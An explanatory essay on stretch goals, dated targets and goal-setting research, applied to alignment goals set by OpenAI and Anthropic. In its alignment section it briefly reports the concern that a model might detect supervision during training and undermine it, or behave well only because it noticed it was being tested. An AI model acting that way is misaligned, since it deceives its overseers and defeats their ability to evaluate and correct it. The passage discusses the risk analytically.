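# Stretch goals and dated targets in research management, and their use for AI alignment

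## What stretch goals and dated research targets are

A stretch goal is a goal that seems impossible with present methods. Companies, government agencies and laboratories set such goals to make people look for new methods, and they often attach a date. In the best-known case, President John F. Kennedy called in 1961 for the United States to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. More recently, AI companies have set dated goals for the safety of their own systems. In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. By then, management researchers had spent decades studying how ambitious goals affect the people who work under them.

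*Stretch goals have enduring appeal, but are the right organisations using them?* (See, Miller and Sitkin, 2023) describes a national survey in which roughly half of respondents said their current employer had used a stretch goal in the past 12 months. The healthcare examples included shorter waiting times and fewer missed appointments. Either could be a stretch goal or just a demanding one, depending on how large a cut the managers want and whether anybody knows how to make it.

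### Difficulty and novelty

Later researchers have built on the definition in *The paradox of stretch goals* (Sitkin, See and colleagues, 2011), which is about organisations pursuing "seemingly impossible" goals. In his lecture slides *Stretch Goals*, Sitkin breaks the idea into two dimensions, extreme difficulty and extreme novelty, and a stretch goal has both. A goal is extremely difficult if it looks out of reach given current practices, skills and knowledge, though nobody may know the true odds of success. It is extremely novel if there is no known path to it.

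Southwest Airlines set a stretch goal when its management ordered crews to turn planes around at the gate in 10 minutes. The airline had lost aircraft from an already small fleet, according to *Mission impossible?* (Cunha, Giustiniano and colleagues, 2017). It needed a new approach to its operations to survive, because doing the old routine faster would not have been enough.

In a trial that Seijts and Latham (2005) describe, the American Pulpwood Association sorted logging crews into matched groups. It gave one group a specific, challenging goal and gave that group's sawyers a meter to count the trees they felled. Those crews immediately outperformed the others. The goal was hard, but every logger already knew how to cut down a tree. Cunha and colleagues call this a high-intensity goal, one that people can reach by working harder but not differently. They cite a quick test from Steve Kerr,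 a management scholar who wrote about stretch goals at General Electric: if people already know how to reach a goal, it is not a stretch goal.

Both dimensions depend on who is doing the work. The consultant Wendy Hirsch, in *Which type of goal has the greatest impact on performance?*, notes that Sitkin and colleagues treat stretch as relative to context, so a task that is impossible for one team may be achievable for another. Cunha and colleagues go further and deny that difficulty can be measured objectively. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge a company's goals. An announced goal may look impossible to the public when the company's researchers already have a fair idea of how to reach it, or look achievable when they don't.

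### Where the practice came from

Kennedy proposed the Moon landing to Congress on 25 May 1961. *BHAG*, an excerpt from Collins and Porras's 1994 book *Built to Last*, reports that the most optimistic scientific assessment at the time gave the mission even odds, and that most experts were more pessimistic. Congress voted an immediate $549 million and billions more over the next five years. Even odds are better than "seemingly impossible", so Apollo is arguably a borderline case under Sitkin's definition. The word "moonshot" nevertheless comes from Apollo, and means a large project aimed at a stretch goal, with or without a date.

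In business, the practice is most closely tied to General Electric in the 1990s and its chief executive Jack Welch. Rise With Drew's *why stretch goals force breakthrough thinking*, a blog post drawing on a book by the journalist Charles Duhigg, traces Welch's enthusiasm to a 1993 trip to Japan and the story of the bullet train. Within six months, every division of the company had a stretch goal. The managers who made aircraft engines proposed to cut defects by 25 percent, but Welch told them to aim for 70 percent. When they called that ridiculous, he gave them three years. In 1998, McTaggart and Gillis reported in *Setting targets to maximize shareholders value* that Welch counted stretch targets among General Electric's three main operating principles.

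Collins and Porras gave managers a catchier name, the "big hairy audacious goal", or BHAG. They paired 18 companies they considered visionary with 18 others, and in 14 of the pairs they found more evidence of such goals at the visionary company. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017) object that advocates, including Collins and Porras, picked their cases after the fact because the companies had succeeded. Such a sample leaves out firms that set an outrageous goal and then went out of business.

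Collins and Porras hold that a good BHAG has a "clear finish line", so that the organisation can know when it has arrived. They also hold that asking whether a company has the right BHAG, or is moving in the right direction, misses the essential point, which is whether the goal creates momentum. A company that wants to energise its staff might accept that standard, but it is a poor one for safety research, where fast progress in the wrong direction can lead people to trust a system they should not.

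### Four things that people run together

In the General Electric engine story, the managers' offer of 25 percent was a hard goal because it was demanding but, by their own estimate, within reach. Welch's 70 percent was a stretch goal. The three-year deadline also made it a dated target, which is a stated result to be reached by a stated date.

A dated target need not be difficult. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a target date of 15 December 2026 for publishing a policy proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. A competent policy team can write such a document with methods it already has. Some stretch goals also have no date, such as General Electric's ambition to be first or second in every market it served.

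The fourth category is a binding commitment, a promise that someone other than the promiser can enforce, such as through a contract, a statute or a regulator. A goal does not become binding by being difficult, dated or public. Kennedy's speech bound nobody until Congress voted the money. Anthropic states in its Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), a public list of safety goals, that the list is "subject to change", though it adds that it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot achieve it. It calls the list a "forcing function" because publishing the goals is meant to make many departments coordinate. This may create real pressure, but through the risk of embarrassment rather than legal enforcement.

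Companies sometimes add a pledge, a public promise of resources or action. In 2023 OpenAI paired its four-year goal with a promise of computing power. Whether a company meets its goal doesn't show whether it kept its pledge, because it might deliver every resource it promised and still not solve the problem, or solve it with a fraction of those resources.

### What can happen to a goal once somebody has set it

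Managers use "commitment" to mean a promise, but in psychology, goal commitment is how determined the people doing the work are to reach the goal they were assigned. It can be low even in a company whose leaders have made emphatic public promises.

Commitment matters because people do not always aim for what their managers told them to aim for. The level they actually aim for is their aspiration level, and the gap between that level and the level they have reached is the attainment discrepancy. Gary and colleagues, following the systems scientist Jay Forrester, model the aspiration level as a weighted average of the assigned goal and current performance, with goal commitment as the weight. In symbols, with G for the assigned goal, P for performance and c for commitment on a scale from 0 to 1:

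aspiration level = c × G + (1 − c) × P

Subtracting performance from both sides gives an attainment discrepancy of c × (G − P). Suppose engineers are assigned a goal of cutting defects by 70 percent and have so far cut them by 20 percent. If they are fully committed, c is 1, so they aim for 70 percent and feel a gap of 50 points. If their commitment falls to 0.4, they aim for 40 percent and feel a gap of only 20 points. The gap has shrunk by more than half even though defects haven't fallen any further. Gary and colleagues call this drift "goal erosion", and it can continue while the official goal stays the same.

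People can also game a target, which means meeting its letter in a way that defeats its purpose. An airline would be gaming a 10-minute turnaround target if it stopped the clock before the bags were aboard. The risk is greater under self-grading, where the organisation that set a target also decides whether it was met.

Sitkin and colleagues argue that stretch goals suit organisations with a strong recent record and slack, which is spare money, staff or equipment that they can use on attempts that may fail. They also argue that the organisations most tempted by stretch goals tend to have neither.

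An outcome goal is a result to reach, while a learning goal is something to find out or a method to master. Wendy Hirsch points out that stretch goals in Sitkin's sense are outcome goals. "Cure this disease by 2035" is an outcome goal. "Find out which of these four mechanisms drives the disease" is a learning goal, and a team can reach it even if the answer is disappointing.

### Alignment, compute and the missing finish line

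Alignment means making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. In 2023 a standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to give answers they prefer. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the four-year goal, says that this method relies on people being able to supervise the system, and that people will not reliably be able to supervise systems much smarter than they are.

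Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that companies use to train, run and study AI models. Safety researchers need it for experiments, and any share promised to them leaves less for the teams that build and sell the next model. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date", spread over four years. Jan Leike, who led the new team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, called it the largest investment in alignment ever made, as AIwire reported in *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

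It is hard to set a date for an alignment goal because there is no agreed test for when the problem is solved. Anyone with a television could check whether Apollo had succeeded, and the engine managers could count defects. OpenAI said in a footnote that part of solving the problem would be to persuade "the machine learning and safety community", with evidence and arguments, that the team had solved it. This falls short of a test because OpenAI did not specify who belongs to the community, how many of its members have to be convinced, or what happens if they disagree.

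Even the goal's scope was loose. OpenAI wrote at the top of the announcement that it wanted to solve the problem within four years, but further down it gave a narrower goal for that period, solving the "core technical challenges". AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, introduced the team as attempting to solve alignment for superintelligent AIs, without qualification.

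The systems the goal concerned did not exist in 2023, so researchers could only try their methods on weaker ones and hope that the results carried over. OpenAI acknowledged that a model might detect supervision during training and undermine it. A model that behaved well only because it had noticed it was being tested would still pass. Without a measure of how much work remains, nobody can use the pace so far to predict when it will finish, so the four-year target was more an ambition than a forecast.

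Parts of the problem can still have target dates. For example, OpenAI planned to train misaligned models on purpose and confirm that its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment. Researchers can score an experiment like that and give it a deadline, but they cannot yet show that passing all such tests would mean the problem is solved.

### Dated goals at two AI companies

In October 2025, OpenAI added two dated goals, an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in a livestream that the company was on track to meet them, as Bellan reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (2025). The goals concern what AI can do, not how safe it is, but they matter for alignment because the 2023 plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human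 level and have it do much of the remaining work.

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The company's roadmap followed in 2026. The table lists the roadmap's dated goals as of 19 October 2026, the day Anthropic retired the roadmap's alignment goal. All the goals listed are in security, misuse, monitoring and policy.

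| Company | Goal | Date set | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment | July 2023 | July 2027 |
| Anthropic | Interpretability that can reliably detect most problems in a model | April 2025 | 2027 |
| OpenAI | AI research assistant at the level of an intern | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Fully automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 |
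| Anthropic | Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | Central records of all critical AI development, with AI checking them for threats | 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | A "strong majority" of a list of key security improvements | 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Anthropic | Policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators | October 2026 | 15 December 2026 |
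| Anthropic | Policy framework on the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why there is none | October 2026 | 15 January 2027 |

OpenAI's 2023 alignment goal is clearly a stretch goal, while the policy papers are ordinary work with a deadline.

Whether such goals do any good depends partly on whether they lead researchers to work harder, take bigger risks, or quietly aim lower. It also depends on whether the company delivers the chips it pledged, which outsiders can confirm only if it publishes figures. Reporting matters too, because as a date approaches, a company that grades itself can announce success, admit a shortfall, move the date or reword the goal, and readers need some way to tell which it has done.

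## How hard goals raise effort, and why research weakens the effect

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed goal-setting theory, hold that people committed to a specific, challenging goal perform better than people with a vague one such as "do your best". More than 500 studies had supported this claim by 2004, according to *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation* (Seijts, Latham and colleagues, 2004). However, most of those studies gave people straightforward tasks that called mainly for effort and persistence, while researchers with a stretch goal don't yet know how to do the task.

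### What a specific goal changes

Locke and Latham describe four ways a goal affects performance. People with a specific goal pay attention to whatever serves it and neglect the rest. They work harder and keep going longer. They also look for better methods, either among those they already know or by working out new ones.

All four help a logger with a set number of trees to fell. For a scientist, narrower attention can be a drawback, since an odd result outside the plan may matter more than the plan. *Goal setting in teams* (Nahrgang, DeRue and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier research in which people with specific learning goals learned less about material outside those goals.

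For the theory to apply, people need to be able to do the task, be committed to the goal, and get feedback on their progress. Feedback is hard to get in alignment because nobody can measure how much of the problem remains.

Locke and Latham's 2002 review, *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation*, covers more than 100 tasks and 40,000 participants, in workplaces as well as laboratories. It draws on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. These put the advantage of a specific, hard goal over "do your best" at between 0.42 and 0.80 standard deviations, a measure that statisticians write as d:

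d = (average score with the goal − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.42 means that the average person with a goal outperforms about 66 percent of the people without one, and a d of 0.80 means about 79 percent. Few management practices this inexpensive have effects this large.

But the "hard" goals in these experiments were much easier than "seemingly impossible" ones. Nahrgang and colleagues set their target at a level that only the top 20 to 25 percent of earlier teams had reached, which they describe as the typical standard in the field. Gary and colleagues found no average gain from stretch goals in an airline simulation. They argue that advocates have applied findings about well-structured tasks to whole organisations without evidence or theory to justify it.

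*Ready Set Goal* (2022), a doctoral thesis on goal setting, offers some evidence on the other side. In three studies, individuals with objectively impossible goals mostly became more productive, provided they accepted the goal. Acceptance is a substantial condition, and people can produce more in pursuit of an impossible goal without finding a new method.

### Why complexity shrinks the effect

Nahrgang and colleagues use the management scholar Robert Wood's breakdown of task complexity. A task is more complex if it involves more separate pieces of information, if people have to coordinate the order of their actions, or if the link between actions and results keeps shifting. Research tends to be complex in all three ways.

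In *Task Complexity as a Moderator of Goal Effects* (1987), Wood, Mento and Locke pooled 125 goal-setting studies from 1966 to 1985 and sorted them by task complexity. The effect of hard goals was strongest for easy tasks such as reaction-time tests and brainstorming (d = 0.76). It was weakest for the most complex group (d = 0.42), which included studies of business simulations, scientific and engineering work, and the research productivity of university staff.

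The meta-analysis still found that goals have a worthwhile effect on scientists, at 0.42. But it measured research productivity, which usually means something like a count of publications, and an experienced academic knows how to publish more papers. We can infer little from this about whether a goal helps anyone solve a problem that everyone has so far failed to solve.

One explanation for the smaller effect is that people have limited attention. Seijts and colleagues describe a 1989 study by Ruth Kanfer and Phillip Ackerman, who used an air traffic control simulation. People who hadn't yet learned the task did worse if they were given a specific high goal than if they were urged to do their best. Kanfer and Ackerman concluded that beginners need their attention to learn the task, and that thinking about a target score takes some of it away.

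Goals can also interfere with the search for a method. In *Goals, Strategy Development, and Task Performance*, Earley, Connolly and Ekegren (1989) asked students to predict share prices from three cues. In the first of three experiments, 34 students made predictions for 100 companies. Some had to do their best, and others had to come within $10 of the actual price. The second experiment, with 88 students, added easier targets of $30 and $20, and one that tightened from $30 to $10 in steps. The third repeated the first with a different formula behind the prices.

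The students with specific, difficult goals searched more among strategies, and their predictions were less accurate. The extra searching hurt them, which counts against the usual defence of stretch goals, that they make people look for new approaches. If a sound method sometimes gives a poor prediction, a person who drops it after each miss will never use it long enough to learn that it is sound. The experiments were small (the third had 30 students) and the participants had no expertise in the task, so the results are better evidence that over-searching happens than of how often it happens among professionals.

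Task complexity may weaken the effect of hard goals less for groups than for individuals. A 2011 meta-analysis by Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends, summarised in Elegant Hack's *The effect of goal setting on group performance*, found that specific, difficult goals raised group performance and that task complexity made no significant difference to the effect. This might be because members of a group can divide up a complicated task and correct one another. However, the lack of a significant difference does not show that complexity has no influence.

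### Goals to learn something

If an outcome goal distracts people from learning, managers could make learning the goal. Seijts and colleagues tested this with 170 final-year business students. Each student ran a simulated mobile phone company that started with 7 percent of the market. The simulation lasted 13 rounds, each representing a year. Students could act in ten areas, including pricing, advertising and alliances, and could buy information about customers and new technology. After the eighth year the industry was deregulated, and strategies that had worked until then became less effective.

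The researchers randomly assigned each student one of three goals. One group had to do its best to win market share, and a second had to reach 21 percent of the market by the end. The third had to identify and carry out at least six strategies for winning market share.

| Goal | Students | Average market share in the last round | Students who reached 21 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 59 | 7.5% | 6 |
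| Reach 21 percent of the market | 61 | 6.4% | 1 |
| Find and use six strategies | 50 | 11.1% | 8 |

The students whose goal was 21 percent were the least likely to reach it. Their average results did not differ significantly from those of the do-your-best group, so the outcome goal seems not to have helped. The learning goal did help. Students who had it bought more information and spent longer on the simulation, about 102 minutes against 91 for the outcome group. Their commitment to the goal also fell less over the simulation, from 3.92 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, compared with a fall from 3.77 to 3.28 in the outcome group.

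The students in the learning group knew there was something to find, because they had been told that six strategies was a difficult but attainable number. Nobody can give a research team that assurance about an unsolved scientific problem.

Research is also mostly teamwork, and the result did not carry over to teams when Nahrgang and colleagues tested it on 80 groups of four undergraduates. Each team defended a territory in a military command simulation, with each member responsible for a quarter of it. Some teams had an outcome goal, stated as points for attack and defence. Others had to do their best to learn the task, and a third set had to learn six specific things, such as how to tell enemy forces apart and how to trade speed against accuracy.

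The teams with the six-item learning goal did worse than both other groups, and the gap was wider in a harder version of the task. The researchers traced much of the gap to coordination. In the harder version, members of these teams shared less information and gave less help outside their own quarter.

This does not quite contradict the earlier experiment. Every team had 90 minutes of training before it received its goal, so the members already knew the basics, and outcome goals work best on familiar tasks. But the result suggests that the form of a learning goal matters. If a research manager hands out a list of things to learn, people may each study the list and stop talking to one another. A general instruction to master the task together avoided this problem in this experiment.

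In *The effects of proximal and distal goals on strategy development*, teams with near-term goals as well as a distant one performed better than teams with only the distant goal, because they put more work into developing strategies. They also set themselves harder goals. This suggests that a target date several years away helps a research programme more when it is combined with useful intermediate goals, though somebody has to know what those are.

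### Who benefits from an impossible goal

The experiments so far concern individuals and small teams over an afternoon. For organisations, Sitkin and colleagues predict the effect of stretch goals from recent performance and slack resources. Sitkin's slides give a prediction for each of the four combinations.

| Recent performance | Slack | Predicted effect of a stretch goal | Predicted likelihood of setting one |
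|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | High | Most helpful | Lowest |
| Strong | Low | Neutral to disruptive | Low |
| Weak | High | Neutral to helpful | High |
| Weak | Low | Most disruptive | Highest |

Recent success matters because it affects how people interpret failures. Confident staff tend to see a setback as information about what to try next, while people who feel threatened may look for a quick fix or retreat into familiar routines. Management scholars call this retreat threat rigidity.

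The last column shows the paradox. Managers of a successful company see little reason to gamble, while those at a struggling company hope that one bold goal will rescue it. The grid also implies that managers look at the wrong variable. Their willingness to set a stretch goal depends mostly on recent performance, but the predicted effect depends more on slack. A weak performer with money to spare is predicted to fare better with a stretch goal than a strong performer without it. These predictions come from theory, and the grid includes no measured effects.

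Field evidence suggests a similar pattern among individual employees. Ahmadi, Jansen and Eggers (2022), in *Using Stretch Goals for Idea Generation Among Employees*, studied how staff at a Fortune 500 company responded to stretch goals for new ideas. The study covered more than 10,000 service employees in over 100 units, according to Forbes' *Why Can Stretch Goals Have Unintended Effects?* (2020). Stretch goals led successful, experienced and senior employees to submit more useful ideas, but other employees could "spin their wheels" and submit worse ones.

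*Stretch Goals - when do they work?* (2020), the Rotterdam School of Management's account of Ahmadi's doctoral version of the study, adds that the goals were best at getting people to take part for the first time and did less to increase the efforts of employees who were already submitting ideas. So the extra ideas came largely from newcomers, who were also the least able to tell a good idea from a bad one. Ahmadi compared the effect to "shooting in the dark" and described the time and money spent on ideas with no commercial value.

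The study counted an idea as fruitful if the company accepted it. That makes sense for a service business, but it is a doubtful measure of originality, because managers may reject the strangest ideas, including the few that would have worked. *Stretch Goals and Radical Creativity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore looked at ideas that depart sharply from existing practice. The first of its two field studies surveyed 346 employees of research and development departments in China. Stretch goals were associated with more radical creativity among employees high in cognitive flexibility, the ability to adapt easily and see a problem from several sides, and with less among those low in it.

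The employees in that survey rated both their own engagement in radical work and their goals, with items such as whether the goal in their unit was "too high". An inventive, confident person might rate both differently from someone less so, whatever goal the company has set. Also, 46 percent of the respondents worked in finance, so much of the "research and development" in the survey is unlike laboratory work. Still, the finding agrees with Ahmadi's on the main point, that the same goal can help one employee and hinder another.

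### Research and the tolerance of failure

Economists have studied which rewards lead people to try a new method when a familiar one is available. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who, in each of two periods, can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method with an unknown chance. The new method is less likely to succeed than the conventional one in the first period, but if it does succeed, it becomes the more likely of the two to succeed in the second.

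Suppose that the conventional method works half the time. The new one has a 40 percent chance of being good, in which case it works nine times in ten, and a 60 percent chance of being poor, in which case it works one time in ten. Its chance of success on the first attempt is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

which is lower than 0.5. If it succeeds, however, it is probably the good kind, and its chance of succeeding again rises to about 0.79. If it fails, the worker can go back to the conventional method. The chance of success in the second period is therefore

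0.42 × 0.79 + 0.58 × 0.5 ≈ 0.62

A worker who explores averages 1.04 successes over the two periods, compared with 1.00 for a worker who uses the conventional method twice. Yet a manager who pays for success in the first period gives workers a reason to avoid the new method. Manso shows that the best contract for exploration tolerates early failure, sometimes even rewards it, and pays for later success. The worker also needs to know that the job will last into the second period.

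Florian Ederer and Manso tested the idea in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Some were paid a share of their profits from all 20 rounds, and others were paid a share of their profits from only the last ten. The second group experimented more and was more likely to find the best place to sell.

*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso, provides evidence from real laboratories by comparing two ways of funding biologists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appointed investigators for five years at a time, reviewed them leniently at the first renewal, and phased out their funding over two years if it let them go. It funded "people, not projects", so investigators could change direction. A standard grant from the National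 Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, paid for a particular project over three to five years, and the money stopped if the agency did not renew the grant.

The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. HHMI appointment was associated with 39 percent more publications and 96 percent more papers among the most cited 1 percent. It was also associated with 35 percent more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's least cited paper from before the appointment. One would expect more hits and more flops from people who are exploring.

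However, HHMI's panels chose scientists whom they expected to do exceptional work, so the scientists' later success may simply reflect good selection. The economists compared each scientist's output before and after appointment, and gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier careers most resembled those of the HHMI scientists. This weighting can correct for differences in publication records, but not for a promising experiment that a panel heard about in an interview and no database recorded.

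HHMI investigators also received generous funding, advice from eminent scientists and considerable prestige, any of which could raise citations. The study is consistent with Manso's model, but it doesn't show how much of the 96 percent is due to tolerance of failure. Both groups were already elite, so it also doesn't show whether ordinary scientists would use the same freedom equally well.

### What to expect of an alignment team

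OpenAI's 2023 target was an outcome goal that nobody had a proven method for reaching. It should have raised effort at first among researchers who accepted it. But the experiments suggest that researchers are likely to put the extra effort into work they already know how to do, such as improving a model's scores on existing safety tests, because that work produces visible results. They are also likely to abandon research directions too early. The learning experiment also suggests that their commitment will fall if years pass and the goal seems no closer.

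Manso's model gives a reason to doubt part of this. If no existing method could solve the problem, a team rewarded only for the final result gains nothing from the familiar approach and should explore. Four years is also long enough to fail at something and start again. But this works only if the company's leaders actually wait. A team that has to justify its budget or computing power every few months keeps returning to the first period of Manso's model, whatever the official deadline. HHMI's investigators had a similar length of time but, unlike the OpenAI team, did not have to deliver a named result by the end.

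Another reason for hope is that alignment researchers at a leading company are more like Ahmadi's senior employees than like undergraduates guessing share prices. OpenAI also had a very successful product in 2023, and the promised compute would count as slack, which on paper puts it in the most favourable of Sitkin's four cells. But the compute has to reach the safety researchers, who may be left waiting for chips even at a company that has plenty.

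All of this extrapolates a long way from the cleanest experiments, which lasted two or three hours and used students. No one has run a multi-year experiment that randomly assigned goals to research laboratories. The likely direction of the effects is clearer than their size. Still, the evidence favours giving such a team learning goals along with the distant outcome, and having its members pursue them jointly. OpenAI's plan to train misaligned models on purpose and check whether its techniques catch them could serve as a learning goal. If the techniques missed the misalignment, the researchers would learn where those techniques fail while there was still time to try something else.

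## How stretch goals change risk-taking and commitment

The same stretch goal can lead one team to risk everything on a new strategy and another to keep the goal officially but quietly work towards something easier. Across many teams, these reactions could make results far more unequal while barely changing the average. Gary and colleagues tested this in two experiments in which people managed a simulated airline.

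### Running an airline three times

The simulation was based on People Express, a real low-cost carrier. Each quarter, participants decided on aircraft orders, hiring, fares, marketing spending and the range of services to offer. Their score was the airline's total profit by the end of its tenth year.

An airline has to grow to make a large profit, but growth is dangerous. New staff take time to recruit and train, so an airline that buys planes too quickly ends up with overworked and inexperienced crews. Service gets worse, employees quit and passengers go elsewhere. Competitors also cut their fares as the airline grows, which can put it out of business if low fares are all it has left to offer. Good decisions may lower profits for a while, so quarterly results are an unreliable guide to whether a decision was good.

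The participants in the first experiment were 134 managers on an executive MBA course, with an average age of 36. The researchers randomly formed them into 50 teams of two or three. Half the teams got a stretch goal of $315 million and the other half a moderate goal of $60 million. The researchers based these goals on pilot tests in which people tried to do their best. About one in ten had reached $315 million, and half had reached $60 million. Each team played the ten years three times, starting over each time, and the researchers compared the third-round results. Ten teams ran out of time before the third round and one made a data entry error, which left 39 teams.

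In the second experiment, 59 university students played alone, 30 with a goal of $820 million and 29 with a goal of $143.5 million. The researchers had raised both goals because participants in further pilot tests did better when they also had annual targets. The students had these targets from the third year on and earned a few dollars for each one they met. Before every round, they rated how much risk they planned to take and how committed they were to their goals.

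The researchers' stretch goals were milder than Sitkin's "seemingly impossible" ones, since one person in ten reaches such a goal without being asked. Gary and colleagues found a simple decision rule for running the airline that earned about $3 billion, 265 percent more than the $820 million goal. The participants knew neither fact, and the goal may well have looked out of reach to them. But a strategy for reaching it existed, and alignment researchers cannot be sure that one exists for their goal.

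| Participants | Goal | Median profit | Mean profit | Standard deviation | Mean ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers in teams | $60m | $120m | $113m | $113m | 1.00 |
| Managers in teams | $315m | $6m | $144m | $219m | 0.66 |
| Students alone | $143.5m | $138m | $149m | $114m | 1.31 |
| Students alone | $820m | $185m | $359m | $533m | 0.67 |

(The text of the authors' version of the paper has the mean and median of the first group the other way round, but the ratio of 1.00 only works if the mean is $113 million.)

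Stretch goals made the results much more unequal. The standard deviation roughly doubled among the managers and more than quadrupled among the students. In the stretch groups, 19 percent of the managers' teams and 13 percent of the students reached their goal or came close. Most of the others finished far below it or near bankruptcy. The median managers' team with a stretch goal made only $6 million in ten years.

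Neither the means nor the medians differed significantly between the stretch and moderate groups. The last column shows the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to judge whether a return is worth the risk. The ratio was lower with stretch goals in both experiments, though the difference was significant only among the students.

The journal's publisher, INFORMS, overstated the findings in the headline of its press release, *New study shows setting stretch goals in organizations undermines organizational performance* (2017). The students' mean profit was $210 million higher with the stretch goal. The standard error of that gap, calculated from the spreads and group sizes, is about $100 million, which makes this borderline evidence of a real gain in the mean. The researchers instead compared the logarithms of profits, a standard way to handle skewed data that gives less weight to the largest profits.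 That might suit someone who owns one airline, but the largest profits matter most to an investor who owns 30.

### Why people gamble when they fall short

Before the third round, the students with the stretch goal planned to take more risk than the others, with an average rating of 6.24 against 4.39 on a scale from 0 to 10. They also changed decisions by more than 30 percent from one quarter to the next significantly more often. The two groups made about the same number of smaller adjustments.

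One explanation comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between risky options. According to Kahneman and Tversky (1984), people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than by their total wealth. Losses hurt more than equal gains please, and each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before.

Heath and colleagues (1999) argue in *Goals as reference points* that a goal can serve as the reference point. Jason Collins retells their example in *Reference dependence*. Sally and Trish usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally sets a goal of 31 and Trish a goal of 39, and both stop, very tired, after 35. Sally has beaten her goal by four and Trish has missed hers by four.

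Suppose a manager can make $60 million for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of $100 million and $10 million. The gamble is worth $55 million on average, slightly less than the certain option. As a simple curve with the right shape, let the pleasure of a gain be the square root of its size in millions of dollars, and the pain of a loss be twice the square root of its size.

If the goal is $50 million, the safe option lands $10 million above it, which feels like +3.2. The gamble lands either $50 million above the goal (+7.1) or $40 million below it (−12.6), for an average of −2.8, so the manager takes the safe option. If the goal is $100 million, the safe option falls $40 million short, which feels like −12.6. The gamble either reaches the goal (0) or falls $90 million short (−19.0), for an average of −9.5, so the manager gambles, even though the options and the odds are the same.

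In experiments published in 2009, Larrick, Heath and Wu confirmed that people with specific, challenging goals chose riskier strategies and gambles than people with easier or vaguer ones. The people with challenging goals also made larger demands in negotiations, which destroyed value. *Goals Gone Wild*, a critical review of goal setting by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2013), describes these experiments and an earlier study in which stretch goals led to more negotiations ending without agreement.

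Expectations can have a similar effect. *When a Gain Becomes a Loss*, which combines experiments with a survey of 4,606 people, links optimism about future wealth to riskier investment choices, because a sure gain can feel like a loss to someone who expected more. If a company's leaders tell everyone to expect a complete solution, researchers might see a useful partial result as a failure.

Taking more risk can improve performance. Knight, Durham and Locke (2001), in *The relationship of team goals, incentives, and efficacy to strategic risk*, gave teams goals of varying difficulty in a different computer simulation. Harder goals led to riskier strategies, which accounted for part of the improvement in performance. Teams with both hard goals and financial incentives did best. The incentives also helped teams carry out their plans, which suggests that risky strategies work better when people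 have a reason to execute them well.

Hard goals made people bolder in both simulations, but boldness raised the typical result in only one. Different tasks could explain this. An airline that grows too fast falls into a spiral of bad service and departing staff, and a manager may not notice until it is too late to recover.

### How a shortfall can close or grow

Gary and colleagues explain their results with two kinds of feedback loop. Balancing loops counteract a change, for example by closing a shortfall, while reinforcing loops lead to more change in the same direction.

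If the attainment discrepancy is small, managers usually begin with local search, which means looking for ways to improve what they already do. An airline manager might lower fares a little or hire a few more mechanics. When performance rises enough to close the gap, the pressure to change goes away.

If the gap is too large for that, managers turn to distant search and try a strategy unlike their current one. Success closes the gap, as with local search. But if the new strategy fails, performance drops, the gap widens, and managers feel more pressure to switch again. The researchers call this reinforcing loop strategy churn. The students in the share price experiments similarly kept abandoning their prediction methods.

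Whether distant search ends in success or churn depends partly on how cheaply people can test a new idea. *Stretch Goals & Distribution of Performance*, an earlier version of the paper, contrasts toothpaste with airliners. A toothpaste company can try new packaging in one small region and drop it if it doesn't sell. An airliner company has to pay for years of design and manufacturing before it has anything to test.

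Alignment research includes some questions that can be tested quickly and others that can't. Researchers can test a new way of detecting deception on a small model within weeks. They cannot test whether it would work on a system much smarter than people, because they don't have one, and a company that waits until it has one may find out too late. A stretch goal is therefore likely to produce plenty of useful exploration on small models, but much less reliable decisions about which findings to trust for more capable systems.

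Commitment is part of another reinforcing loop. People who keep missing a goal come to believe they can't reach it and become less committed to it. They then aim lower and put less effort into searching, so they keep missing it. A manager who does well early on becomes more committed, works harder and does better still. Small early differences in skill or luck can therefore grow into large differences in results, which helps explain why a few participants did so much better than everyone else.

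The last loop starts when an organisation is close to failure. Its managers stop comparing their performance with the goal and think about survival. In the researchers' phrase, "I'm falling far short of the assigned goal" becomes "I'm not dead yet". The managers stop taking risks, which saves some organisations from bankruptcy but also prevents them from finding a better strategy, so they tend to stay close to failure. A research team that expects its company to close it down could similarly stick to small, safe papers.

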